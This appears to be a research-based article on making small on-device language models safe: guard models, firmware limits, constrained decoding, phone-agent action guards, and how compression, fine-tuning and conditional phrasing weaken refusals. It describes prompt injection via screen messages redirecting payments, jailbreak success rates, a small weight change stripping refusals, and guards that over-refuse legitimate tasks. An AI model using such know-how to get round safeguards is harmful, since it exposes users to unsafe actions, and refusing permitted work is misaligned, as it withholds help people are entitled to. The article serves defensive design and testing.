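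A maker can make the guard's task easier by splitting a complicated rule into simple questions and combining the answers in ordinary code. For the medical rule, the software could block a message if the answer to "Does this text ask about a medicine or a symptom?" is yes and the answer to "Is this text about a food allergy?" is no. This follows Apple's advice to take conditions out of the prompt. It is slower, because each question needs another pass through a guard as large as the assistant. Memory is also a problem, since Shieldstral at 4 bits would take 1.5 GB and double the phone's total to 3 GB. Mistral AI promotes it as running on a 16 GB GPU, which is a server or desktop part. For an oven whose rules will hardly change in ten years, a small classifier trained on those rules is cheaper and probably more dependable. A custom-policy guard makes more sense on a phone, where one copy could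 serve many apps with their own rules.

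## The case for limiting what the device can say and do

A device maker can also assume that the model will sometimes fail to follow its instructions, and design the product so that these failures do little harm. The maker puts the most important rules in ordinary program code, which applies them the same way every time, and uses the model only for the parts of the job that need language.

A home-automation test shows that a written rule can do little on its own. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with a working system's prompts and the device lists of a real household and a real office. The prompt instructed each model to return an empty list if the requested device did not exist, and never to substitute another. It included a worked example and a warning that acting on the wrong device is "far worse than doing nothing".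 Gemma 4 E2B, Google's "effective 2B" model, still issued a command in response to 87.2% of requests for devices that the building did not have.

### Permissions and the firmware limit

The model writes requests such as set_temperature(260), and the oven's software carries out only those that use functions the maker has allowed. If those functions can only set a temperature, set a timer or show a recipe, nothing the model writes can start the self-cleaning cycle.

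The firmware, the program stored on the oven's control board, then checks the number. If it is above 230, the firmware rejects the request and leaves the setting unchanged. The check works the same way whether the model made an error, a guest's prompt manipulated it or someone installed an altered model. It is also easy to test, because an oven has only a few hundred possible settings, while people can phrase requests in endless ways.

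The firmware needs a time limit as well as a temperature limit, because an hour at 230 °C is ordinary baking but ten hours with nobody home may not be safe. It should also reject a request for 260 °C instead of lowering it to 230, or the model's reply to the guest might give the temperature as 260. For the same reason, the oven should announce the setting that the control board reports, not the one the model wrote.

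Phones already restrict access to personal data this way. Apple's developer talk *Deep dive into the Foundation Models framework* describes a game in which the model can call a function that looks up the player's contacts. The first time it does, the phone asks the player for the usual permission. If the player refuses, the game carries on without the contacts.

### Allowing only listed outputs

Constrained decoding works one step earlier, while the model is still writing. At each step the model gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. Constrained decoding first adds a mask mᵢ, which is 0 for an allowed token and minus infinity for any other:

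pᵢ = exp(zᵢ + mᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ + mⱼ)

Since exp(−∞) is 0, the model cannot choose a forbidden token. Suppose a guest asks the oven about football and the software allows only three outputs: "bake", "timer" and "none". Ignoring all but four tokens, the step could look like this:

| Next token | Score | Probability | Score with mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 3 | 64% | −∞ | 0% |
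| "none" | 2 | 24% | 2 | 67% |
| "bake" | 1 | 9% | 1 | 24% |
| "timer" | 0 | 3% | 0 | 9% |

Without the mask, the model would probably have replied with text about football. With it, the most probable output is "none", and the oven does nothing. But if "bake" had scored 2 and "none" had scored 1, the model would have output "bake" even with the mask, and the oven would have heated up in response to a question about football.

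The software repeats this for every token. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes a "completion engine" that checks which tokens could validly follow the text so far and returns a new mask. After "bake", for example, the engine would allow only a number. The technique needs no retraining or change to the prompt. Apple's framework lets developers specify a list of permitted texts or a range for a number, so an oven app could limit the temperature to between 50 and 230.

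*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that masking generally improves answers as well as their format. At each step, the software divides the probability of each allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens, which is at most 1. Every allowed answer therefore becomes at least as probable as before, including the right one if it is allowed. However, allowed wrong answers also become more probable, sometimes by more than the right one.

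*AdapTrack* (2025) gives an example from programming. After the software banned a function called matrix_rank, the most probable choice became matrix_power, at 57.7%. The software still allowed "matrix" as a first token, so the model could start writing the banned name and then have to finish it as something else. Similarly, an oven model starting to write 260 could write the 2 and then have to continue with an allowed digit, giving 200 or 230, neither of which the guest asked for. A simple check in code would catch many such cases by comparing the number in the command with the number in the guest's request, but it would not help when the request has no number, as in "a bit hotter".

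### Valid commands that are still wrong

Constrained decoding can also make a small model less likely to decline. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 200 requests that one of ten software tools fit and 200 that none fit, in English and Korean. For each request, the model had to choose a tool or answer "None", which was always an allowed output. When the smallest model gave one-line answers in English, constrained decoding made it choose the correct tool more often (43.0%, up from 16.5%) but correctly answer "None" less often (35.5%, down from 59.0%).

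In four of the six combinations of model and language, constrained decoding clearly reduced how often the models correctly declined to answer, by up to 29.5 points, compared with letting them answer freely at greater length. It produced no clear increase in the other two. Compared with one-line answers, constrained decoding turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals, but 545 of the originals had contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the technique repairs garbled output without improving the model's judgment.

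Small models often choose a valid but wrong function. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), constrained decoding eliminated invented function names, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model still picked a wrong function from the list 24.5% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter model 9.5% of the time. Kasnesis and colleagues counted 70 commands that their models issued in response to requests for devices the building lacked. Of these, 53 named a different device that did exist there, so a list of valid devices would not have stopped them.

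Their small models also made opposite errors. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 issued commands for two thirds of the absent devices. The 4-billion version returned an empty list for 73% of the requests it should have carried out, and the 0.8-billion version returned an empty list every time.

The harm a wrong choice can do depends on which functions the model can call. Turning on the wrong lamp is a nuisance, but unlocking the front door instead of the garden shed could let in a burglar. The maker should remove any function that would be dangerous to trigger by mistake, or require a person to confirm it before it runs.

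The same limitation applies to text. Apple's developer documentation, *Generating Swift data structures with guided generation*, says that the technique prevents malformed output, not that it makes the content true or harmless. If the format includes a field for a spoken reply, the model can put an invented dose of ibuprofen in it and still satisfy every constraint.

### Prepared answers and confirmations

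The maker can write answers on risky subjects in advance, instead of letting the model generate them, and store each answer as a numbered card. When someone mentions a burn, the model would output only a card number, and the software would show or read out the maker's text about burns. A doctor could check forty such cards in an afternoon, which is impossible for everything a language model might say about burns. The cards would also let the maker replace its blanket ban on medical advice with a few approved answers.

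Developers are considering similar designs for less serious reasons. In Apple's developer forum thread *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer whose app triggered a false alarm asks whether the model should return only verified ID numbers, while the app displays the facts about each player. The home-automation system that Kasnesis and colleagues tested also has a catalog of ready-made automations. In live use, it matched several requests directly to the catalog without using a model to write the code.

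Retrieval covers more questions than a set of cards. The device searches documents the maker has approved, such as the oven's manual and a food-safety guide, and presents the passage that best matches the question. If the model rewords the passage, it can change a temperature or drop a "not", so the device should present safety-critical text word for word. The search can still find the wrong passage, and the model can pick the wrong card, so showing the title first gives the user a chance to notice the mistake.

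Confirmation suits actions that are sometimes right but harmful when wrong. Before a long bake, the oven could display "Heat to 220 °C for 3 hours?" and wait for someone to press a button. Ordinary code should generate that question from the actual command, because a model that produces the wrong command may also describe it wrongly. Requiring a physical button also prevents a voice on the television from confirming the action. But a family that has to confirm every timer will soon press the button without reading, so the maker should require confirmation only for the few actions that need it.

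### Four decisions around one model

An assistant that answers open questions needs several of these measures at once, and they have to share information. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, built a system of this kind around Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. The software makes four decisions about each request:

1. Admission: should the request go any further? A match with a list of harmless phrasings lets it through. Otherwise, a match with a forbidden pattern or an alarm from Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's jailbreak classifier, stops it.
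2. Routing: which instructions apply? The software finds similar requests among examples that the developer has labeled, and a language model uses them to choose a category. A request that suggests a risk of self-harm, for instance, brings in special instructions.
3. Evidence: is there a good source for the answer? The software searches a set of documents and gives the model the best passages, but only if they match the request closely enough.
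4. Release: may the user see the answer? The software screens it for harmful content, compares several versions of it for consistency, and has the language model check it against the passages from the evidence step. If the answer fails, the user gets a safe alternative.

The system also logs each decision with its reasons. Such a log would help an oven maker only if an owner agreed to share it.

To test how much the connections matter, Zhou and colleagues withheld the passages from the release check and changed nothing else. On 200 questions, the share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. The system mainly became too strict, blocking 34.0% of answers instead of 5.5%, while the answers it released were about as faithful to the passages as before. In another test, the admission check still ran but the software ignored its rejections. The share of harmful requests that the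 system stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. This drop is unsurprising, but it shows developers the risk of logging alarms without acting on them.

On the 400 harmful prompts of HarmBench, attacks succeeded 15.75% of the time against the model alone and 0.25% of the time against the full system. Removing the release check made no difference, while removing the admission check at the start raised the rate to 6.75%. Most of the protection against openly harmful requests therefore came from the admission check. But the system also blocked more harmless requests than the model alone did, 10.5% compared with 1.5% on a different set of prompts.

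Zhou and colleagues also assembled 600 test cases, mostly from existing benchmarks, and the system handled 498 (83%) correctly. It did best on questions likely to make a model invent facts (97%) and worst on answers whose safety is a matter of judgment, such as comparisons between protected groups (70%). It handled 81% of harmful or hostile requests correctly.

SAFESHIELD would be slow on a phone because its consistency check needs several versions of each answer. One experiment used five, which would take 25 seconds for 100-token answers at 20 tokens per second. The system also treats each request separately, so a user could spread a harmful question over several turns. A phone maker could reasonably adopt the admission check and the comparison with retrieved passages, and use the consistency check only for short answers on risky subjects.

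### Checking a phone agent's next tap

A phone agent, which operates apps by tapping and typing, is harder to limit than an oven. It may need to do nearly everything its owner can do, and a list of allowed functions can't distinguish sending $30 to the right person from sending it to the wrong one. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) trained small guard models to check each action on the phone before the agent carries it out.

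The guard receives the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action and up to three earlier steps, which is often too little. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Daniel $30, and the agent finds Daniel's number in a chat at step 2. When the agent selects a recipient in the payment app at step 6, the chat is no longer in the guard's input. The guard therefore keeps a short written memory and updates it at every step. One part records what the user has authorized, including Daniel's number. Another records conflicts and instructions that came from the screen instead of the user, such as a message telling the agent to pay someone else. A list of completed operations helps the guard detect an attempt to pay twice.

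Each step in the training data has two labels. "Unsafe" marks only the action that does the damage, such as tapping "Confirm" at step 9. "Block" marks whether the guard should stop the agent. The guard may block from the first action that cannot be explained by the user's request, here choosing the wrong recipient at step 6, and must block at step 9. With only one label, a guard has to treat harmless preparation as unsafe to learn to stop an attack early, and it then interrupts legitimate tasks too.

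A screen does not always show which tap will complete an operation. In Dropbox, "Delete link" opens a confirmation dialog, but "Share" takes effect immediately. Training therefore does not penalize the guard for treating an ambiguous button as the final tap when the operation is unauthorized.

The labels are based on what actually happened, for example whether money moved. Zhang and colleagues built a test environment of 32 apps, 22 of them simulated, that records the effect of every action. The guard first learned from 21,605 steps that Gemini 3.8 Flash had explained. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for blocking the damaging action and penalized it for stepping in too early. The test set, MobileVeto, has 210 harmful episodes, each paired with a legitimate one that involves the same operation:

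| Guard | Blocks the damaging action (%) | Blocks too early (%) | Interrupts a legitimate task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B with a detailed prompt | 64.5 | 58.6 | 75.7 |
| MobileGrail, trained from Qwen3.5-2B | 76.2 | 5.2 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the cloud | 95.5 | 13.4 | 7.6 |

The untrained model interrupted three quarters of the legitimate tasks, even though its prompt was much longer than MobileGrail's and included rules for individual apps and many examples. This is more evidence that small models gain more from training than from instructions. Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of memory, using 35 pairs of identical actions, one authorized and one not. A version of the guard with the full memory judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs, but a version without the record of authorization did so in only 7.

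In a live test on 110 tasks that included attacks, MobileGrail reduced the number of fully successful attacks on a 27-billion-parameter agent from 13 to 3. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18 because an attack that the guard interrupts halfway counts as partly successful. The agent also completed 58 tasks instead of 48, since the guard gives a reason for each block and the agent can return to the user's request.

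On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite chip, a 4-bit version of MobileGrail without the reinforcement learning used 3.67 GiB of memory and took a median of 4.7 seconds per action, which would add about 47 seconds to a ten-step task. Running the guard locally keeps the screens private only if the agent is local too, and a 27-billion-parameter agent would have to run on a server. MobileGrail also let about a fifth of the damaging actions through, so a banking app should still ask for a PIN before it sends money.

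### Sending hard cases to a larger model

If a request is too difficult for the small model, the device can pass it to a larger one. Apple's Foundation Models framework now lets apps use server models such as Claude and Gemini through the same programming interface as the model on the phone. Deciding which requests to send is hard, because a small model that misinterprets a request may also be wrong about whether the larger one is needed.

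Kasnesis and colleagues avoid this by sorting requests by type of task, such as switching a device on or writing a new automation, before handling them. In a live test, they sent only planning and programming to a large hosted model and kept the rest local. Excluding three cases that failed for technical reasons, the system handled 39 of 43 requests correctly, the same as when the hosted model did everything, at 28% of the cost. With no hosted model, it handled 35 correctly. All the local models ran on a machine with 128 GB of memory, so a phone or oven would probably have to send more of its work to a hosted model.

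The larger model also needs limits. When a user asked for the lights to come on whenever the living-room door opened, the fully hosted version switched on every light in the house. The versions with local models correctly replied that there was no sensor on the door.

*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a cloud model can correct a very small local one. The local model has 28 million parameters and is meant for watches and smart glasses. It writes the first four to eight words of a reply almost instantly, and a 235-billion-parameter cloud model continues the sentence. The pair received 80 prompts that an assistant should not answer directly. The local model refused 31. Of the other 49 replies, the cloud model steered 33 to a harmless ending. The remaining 16, one in five of the original prompts, were neither refused nor steered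 to a harmless ending.

Sixteen failures in 80 prompts is a weak result for a safety measure that involves such a large model. The user has already seen the small model's opening words by the time the cloud model takes over, and sometimes those words began giving instructions, as with a question about cracking software. Cheng and colleagues did not report how the cloud model handled the same prompts alone, so it is unclear whether the small model's openings caused the failures. A safer design would withhold the small model's words on risky subjects, but it would lose the instant response that the system is meant to provide.

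Escalation also gives up much of what makes an on-device model attractive. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that every query in their system reaches the cloud. Sending only the hard cases reduces the data sent, but the hard cases are often the private ones, such as questions about drugs or self-harm. A phone could ask the user before sending them. The oven has no connection, so its maker has to use a prepared answer or a plain refusal.

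### Products that suit these limits

Limits in code suit products that have few actions and whose maker can define the dangerous ones with a number or a list, such as ovens, heaters, lights and many car controls. In these products, the model mainly turns requests like "give the bread another ten minutes" into one of a few commands, and most mistakes are easy to undo.

Limits on output and actions do much less for a tutor, a companion toy or a general phone assistant, because these products exist to hold conversations and what they say can itself cause harm. Such limits cannot enforce even an oven assistant's rule about discussing only cooking. No token mask can separate a sentence about pasta from a sentence about football, since the two share most of their words. The maker could restrict the output to recipe cards, but then the assistant could not explain why a sauce had curdled. If a product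 has to answer such questions freely, its maker also needs safety training and a classifier.

Limiting what a hospital robot can do prevents only some harms. Code can cap its speed and keep it out of certain rooms, but such limits can't make it respond to an emergency. One of the harmful orders in Nakao and Takemoto's test was to ignore an emergency alarm. To guard against that, the hospital would have to connect the alarm to the nurses' station by a route that bypasses the model.

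## Whether trained-in safety survives compression, modification and unfamiliar wording

Products that hold open conversations depend heavily on safety training, but people seldom talk to the exact model that the developer trained and tested. The device maker compresses it to fit the hardware and often fine-tunes it for the product, and users then phrase requests in ways the training examples didn't cover. People who favor training expect safe behavior to survive this, or expect the maker to be able to restore it. Skeptics expect it to weaken without anyone noticing. The usual practice partly supports the skeptics. Ferrara (2026) observes in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that developers evaluate a model at full precision and that people rarely recheck the compressed version.

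### How rounding can change a refusal

The rounding errors of 4-bit quantization slightly change the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. Let m be the score for the first word of a refusal minus the score for the first word of a helpful reply, and let e be the change that rounding causes in this margin. The compressed model's margin is then

m′ = m + e

If a model favors refusing by a margin of 4 and compression shifts that margin by −0.3, the model still refuses. If the original margin is only 0.2, the same shift brings it to −0.1 and the model starts to help. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain why compression mostly changes close decisions. Refusals are especially vulnerable because a model largely settles whether to refuse in the first few tokens of its reply, so a single different word at the start can change everything after it.

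Benchmark scores can stay almost the same despite many such changes, because gains and losses cancel out. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) includes a test of a 1-billion-parameter reward model, which scores replies so that a developer can train on the better ones. Rounding to 4 bits reversed about 119 of its choices between 2,985 pairs of replies (3.99%), but its accuracy moved by only 0.03 percentage points, a net change of one pair.

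Cancellation does not explain why a refusal rate sometimes moves clearly in one direction. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, investigated this with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. If W stands for the original weights and E for their rounding errors, Kaya's test models had the weights

W + a × E

Setting a = 1 gives the ordinary 4-bit model, a = −1 reverses the direction of every error, and a = ½ halves the size of the errors. Other test models had random errors of the same size as the real ones.

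The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% when rounded to 4 bits. The change grew roughly in proportion to the size of the rounding errors. Errors half as large already cut compliance by 5.8 points, while the model predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as before, so a maker who checked only general quality would have missed the change. The pattern of the errors mattered as well as their size, since random errors changed compliance by only about one point on average, and reversing the rounding errors appeared to reverse the direction of the change.

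That Llama model also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 became less safe in a different test, which started its reply with eight tokens of a compliant answer. It continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time at 4 bits, up from 18.0%. (Kaya's own reading of a sample of the replies put the increase at 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error.) A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 showed no clear change in either test, and neither did any model at 8 bits. Nothing that Kaya measured could predict which 4-bit versions would change, so it is worth comparing each one with its original.

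### Bit width, method and model size

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 versions of six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each format, the table gives the largest change in refusal rate for any of the models, as judged by another language model:

| Format | Largest change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 8 bits | 2.6 |
| 6 bits | 1.8 |
| 5 bits | 2.7 |
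| 4 bits | 2.7 |
| 3 bits | 8.2 |
| 2 bits | 16.4 |
| 4 bits, AWQ method | 56.8 |
| 4 bits, GPTQ method | 51.4 |

The first six rows are formats of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. AWQ and GPTQ round based on sample text to preserve general quality, and they often did. But in ten of the 51 versions, seven of them made with AWQ or GPTQ, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers held roughly steady or improved.

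Smaller models mostly lost more. On Kadadekar's direct measure of refusal, which shows somewhat larger losses than the judge did, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. The 3-billion version lost 23 and 21, and the 7-billion Mistral lost 16 and 12. But Microsoft's Phi-2, about the size of the larger Llama, lost 55 points with GPTQ.

These results conflict with those of Kaya, who made an AWQ version of the same 3-billion-parameter Llama and found no clear change in its response to jailbreaks. The GPTQ version complied with them less than the original did. The two researchers used different prompts and different rounding software, either of which could explain the conflict. A device maker therefore can't judge a compressed model's safety by the name of the compression method, or by someone else's test of a version made with different tools.

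*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared two sizes of Qwen3 on the unsafe requests of SORRY-Bench. The 4-billion-parameter model fulfilled 14.7% of them at full precision, 13.3% at 8 bits and 19.0% at 4 bits. The difference between full precision and 4 bits is 13 replies out of 300, so it could be chance. The 1.7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 56.7% at full precision, 59.8% at 8 bits and 77.6% at 4 bits. However, 42% of its 4-bit replies were repetitive nonsense, up from 3%, and the judge may have counted some of them as compliance. Its score on a programming test also fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, so a developer would probably notice the damage before releasing that version.

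A model that loses its refusals is more dangerous if it stays useful. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's accuracy on medical exam questions fell by only 1.7% at 4 bits, the smallest loss of any model in the study, while its refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell by 17.8%, the largest loss.

Compression seems to weaken safety training less in models too large for a phone. In *MOMAT* (2026), a quantized 7-billion-parameter model complied with harmful requests more often than the original, by 3.0 points on one set of prompts and 4.4 on another, while a 13-billion-parameter model complied slightly less often on both. Together, the studies suggest that compression weakens safety more in small models, though the variation between model families and rounding methods is about as large as the effect of size.

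Device makers can compress a model's working memory of the conversation, called the KV cache, as well as its weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that when this memory was stored with fewer bits, one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. Pruning, which deletes the weights that seem to matter least, can also reduce safety. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) found that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 lost at most 2% of its safety after pruning removed a fifth of its weights, but that some other small models deteriorated quickly. Makers should therefore run their safety tests after all these settings are final.

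### Training while compressing

Another approach is quantization-aware training, in which the developer applies the rounding during training, as Fedorov and colleagues did with Meta's guard. Google releases Gemma 4 models trained this way. The method preserves general ability but doesn't automatically preserve refusals.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, compressed a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in several ways, using harmless conversations wherever a method needed training data. The original model gave in to 0.3% of harmful requests. The compressed versions gave in to these percentages:

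| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding, then fine-tuning (AQLM) | 17.1 | 18.5 | 28.6 | 40.1 |
| Quantization-aware training (LLM-QAT) | 15.1 | 16.9 | 25.4 | 36.9 |
| Rounding plus a trained adapter (QLoRA) | 41.7 | 42.3 | 67.3 | 82.0 |
| Repair with *Q-resafe* | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 12.4 |

Going from the original to 8 bits added at least 14 points for the three unrepaired methods, while going from 8 to 4 bits added less than two in every row. Rounding is unlikely to have caused the first jump, since Kaya's 8-bit models, which had no extra training, showed no clear change. Most of the damage probably came from the accompanying training, which rewarded useful answers and contained no refusals. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reviews earlier studies and likewise reports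 that quantization-aware training tends to weaken safety. Below 4 bits, the rounding itself clearly starts to matter.

As a precaution, a device maker can therefore include both refusals and harmless requests that deserve an answer in any training done during compression. Large vendors may already do so. Kaya's tests did not cover models that vendors had compressed with their own training, so the results may not apply to the models that come with a new phone.

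### Repairing the compressed model

Chen and colleagues repair a compressed model by using preference training to teach it to favor the original model's answers over its own on the same prompts. They change only the weights that seem to matter most for safety, to preserve the model's other abilities. Changing 60% of the weights reduced the 4-bit model's failure rate to 1.8% and took 1.2 hours on a data-center chip, while changing only 20% left the rate at 13.9%.

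Another remedy is to leave the safety-critical weights uncompressed. In a test that varied how Llama 2 picked its words, the original complied with 29.8% of harmful requests, an ordinary 4-bit AWQ version with 37.1%, and a version that kept those weights at 16 bits with 30.6%. Al Hakim and colleagues propose much the same approach, and found that compression harmed safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English, which an English-only test would miss.

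The extra memory required depends on how many weights need protection. If 5% stay at 16 bits and the rest go to 4, the average is 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.6 bits, and a 3-billion-parameter model grows from 1.5 GB to about 1.7 GB. But Chen and colleagues' default setting treats 60% of the weights as critical. If they used it in this test too, the average weight took 11.2 bits, and the same model would need 4.2 GB, losing most of the memory saved by compression.

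Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, repair a model that has lost refusals through fine-tuning, and do so while compressing it. They first train a simple classifier for each layer of the original model, which learns a boundary between the layer's internal activity for harmful and for harmless requests. Fine-tuning blurs this boundary. The method then chooses the rounding settings to minimize one of two quantities, depending on the request:

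harmless: ‖W × h − W′ × h′‖²
harmful: λ × log(1 + exp(−(w · h′ + b)))

Here W and h are a layer's weights and input before compression, W′ and h′ are its weights and input afterward, w and b define the boundary, and λ sets how much the second quantity counts. The first quantity is small when the compressed layer produces nearly the same output as before, which preserves ability. The second is small when the activity for a harmful request lies well on the harmful side of the boundary, which makes a refusal more likely.

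On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the repair reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 37.3% to 7.6%, and accuracy fell by less than one point. It took under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Four of the five training sets contained deliberately harmful examples, so a manufacturer that doesn't add such examples should expect a smaller benefit. With the clean set, the rate fell from 3.1% to 0.8%. The repaired model also used 8 bits, which is milder compression than most phones require.

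Little evidence supports any of these repairs in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They also need testing on harmless requests, in case they cause over-refusal.

### How few weights safety depends on

Safe behavior can be fragile because much of it depends on a small part of the model. In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, Karamat and Chamon (2026) changed 0.19% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. After the change, 53% of the model's replies to harmful requests contained no refusal, while its accuracy on a set of general benchmarks fell from 52.2% to 51.6%.

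The result fits the pattern in the compression studies, where general ability and refusals can change separately. It gives less reason to worry about accidental changes, because 0.19% of a model this large is still about 13 million weights, and Karamat and Chamon chose them deliberately. They simulated the change in software and did not show that a hardware fault could cause it. They also tested only one older model, so it is unknown whether safety is as concentrated in a current model with 3 billion parameters.

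Restoring safety seems to take more changes than removing it. Chen and colleagues had to adjust more than half the weights of the same Llama 2 model to bring its refusal rate back near the original's. The two experiments used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that protecting a few weights may not be enough.

### Locked devices and downloadable models

Anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals, as Kaya points out. Trained-in safety in a downloadable model therefore protects people who want it but does little against anyone determined to remove it. Other people also compress and republish these models, often with a single command, and the original developer cannot test every copy.

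On a locked oven, which runs only software signed by its maker, a guest can influence the model with words but can't replace it. The maker also knows exactly which weights are in each oven, and the rounding errors don't change after the oven leaves the factory, so one test of that version covers every oven. A separate guard such as *LiteLMGuard* survives changes to the assistant, but a person who fully controls the device can delete it.

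On a locked device, the maker's own fine-tuning is a more likely problem than tampering. Harmless training data weakened refusals in Budathoki and colleagues' experiments and in several others that Tan and colleagues cite. An oven maker who trains an adapter only on recipes could weaken the model's refusals without knowing it.

### Requests in an unfamiliar form

Compression and fine-tuning happen before the sale, so the maker can at least test for their effects. Users' wording is harder to control because they can ask for the same thing in many ways.

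In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests phrased as commands and rewrote each in seven other grammatical forms, including conditional sentences and questions in the past, present and future tense. For the oven, which is banned from giving medical advice, "Tell me how much ibuprofen a child can take" could become "If a child had a fever, how much ibuprofen could they take?" The meaning hardly changes, and neither version is worded to trick the model.

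The study tested 16 models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model was given every request ten times and failed if it gave at least one harmful answer. All 16 models failed most often when requests were phrased as conditional sentences. Compared with commands, this phrasing raised the failure rate by between 15 percentage points (the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3) and 71 points (the 8-billion-parameter Apertus). In three families the larger model had the bigger gap, so size was not a reliable protection. The only phone-sized model in the study was the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, whose failure rate rose by 60 points.

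Ten tries make the problem look worse than it would be for someone who asks once. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of at least one in ten tries is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

With p at 10%, this is already 65%. When the small Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so that only one try counted, the gap was 24 points, which is still large for a change of grammar.

The models seem to detect harm about equally well whatever the grammatical form of the request. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could tell harmful requests from harmless ones about equally well in every form, though only about 70% of the time. But the form affects whether the model acts on that information. Klerings and colleagues found a feature inside the small Gemma that is active when a request is a command. When they strengthened it, the model refused every harmful request it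 had previously answered, in every grammatical form. Strengthening random features made it refuse only 18% of them. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests, which were chosen to resemble harmful ones, so the result explains the behavior but does not provide a usable fix.

The likely cause is the training data. In three public collections, commands made up between 59% and 87% of the requests, depending on the collection and the stage of training. To test this, Klerings and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama three times with different safety examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that led to at least one harmful answer in ten tries:

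| Form of the request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |
| Past-tense question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Conditional sentence | 90 | 85 | 8 |

Training on safety examples with varied phrasing cut failures on conditional sentences from 85% to 8% and left general ability about the same. But failures on plain commands rose from 0% to 23%, the highest rate of any form. The new training set had fewer safety examples phrased as commands, so adding varied examples is probably safer than replacing existing ones.

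Product rules may also fail when a request is worded in an unfamiliar way, though none of these studies tested such rules. A model in an oven that learns to decline football questions from examples such as "Explain the offside rule" may still respond with an explanation when a user says "I've always wondered how offside works." The maker can easily address this by having a teacher model rewrite each training example in a dozen forms.

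Teaching a model the reasons for a rule may carry over further than teaching it more examples of the rule. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them on fictional dilemmas. Training them to advise people on ethical problems nearly eliminated the models' misbehavior in the test, although the training cases looked quite different. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved their scores on it but not their results in separate audits.

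Those models are far larger than any that run on a phone, and a small model may not learn principles as well. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on o1-mini's careful discussions of sensitive subjects, it became less safe. For now, a device maker has better reason to vary the wording than to rely on explanations.

### The reply from those who favor training

People who favor training can accept nearly all of this evidence and still defend their approach for locked devices. Most people who talk to an oven aren't trying to get around its safeguards, and they will never write the first eight words of its answer or repeat a request ten times. The maker can also test the compressed model, repair any safe behavior that compression damaged, and test it again before shipping.

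The part about testing and repair is convincing because the failures in the compression studies were easy to measure and the repairs took hours or less. A company with the budget to design an oven can also afford to run a few thousand prompts through the model inside it.

Few ordinary users ask for help with weapons, but many will break a product rule without meaning to. A parent who asks, "If my son had a fever, how much ibuprofen would he need?" is no adversary, yet the question has the form in which refusals failed most often. For product rules, the main test that training has to pass is whether the model follows them when honest users ask in their own words.

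### A test that would settle the question

Studies of compression have mostly measured general harm rather than whether a model follows a product's own rules, and studies of repairs used models with 7 billion parameters or more. A decisive experiment would compare four versions of one model with about 3 billion parameters: the original, a compressed one, one fine-tuned for a product, and one fine-tuned and then compressed. Testing an 8-bit version as well would show how many answers change for no important reason.

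All of the versions would answer the same prompts, none of which had appeared in training or repair. The prompts should include harmful requests, requests that break the deployment policy, and harmless requests that resemble both, each in several grammatical forms. The number of prompts matters because so many individual answers change by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size d in the refusal rate, when a share f of the answers changes in either direction, the test needs roughly

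n ≈ 7.8 × f ÷ d²

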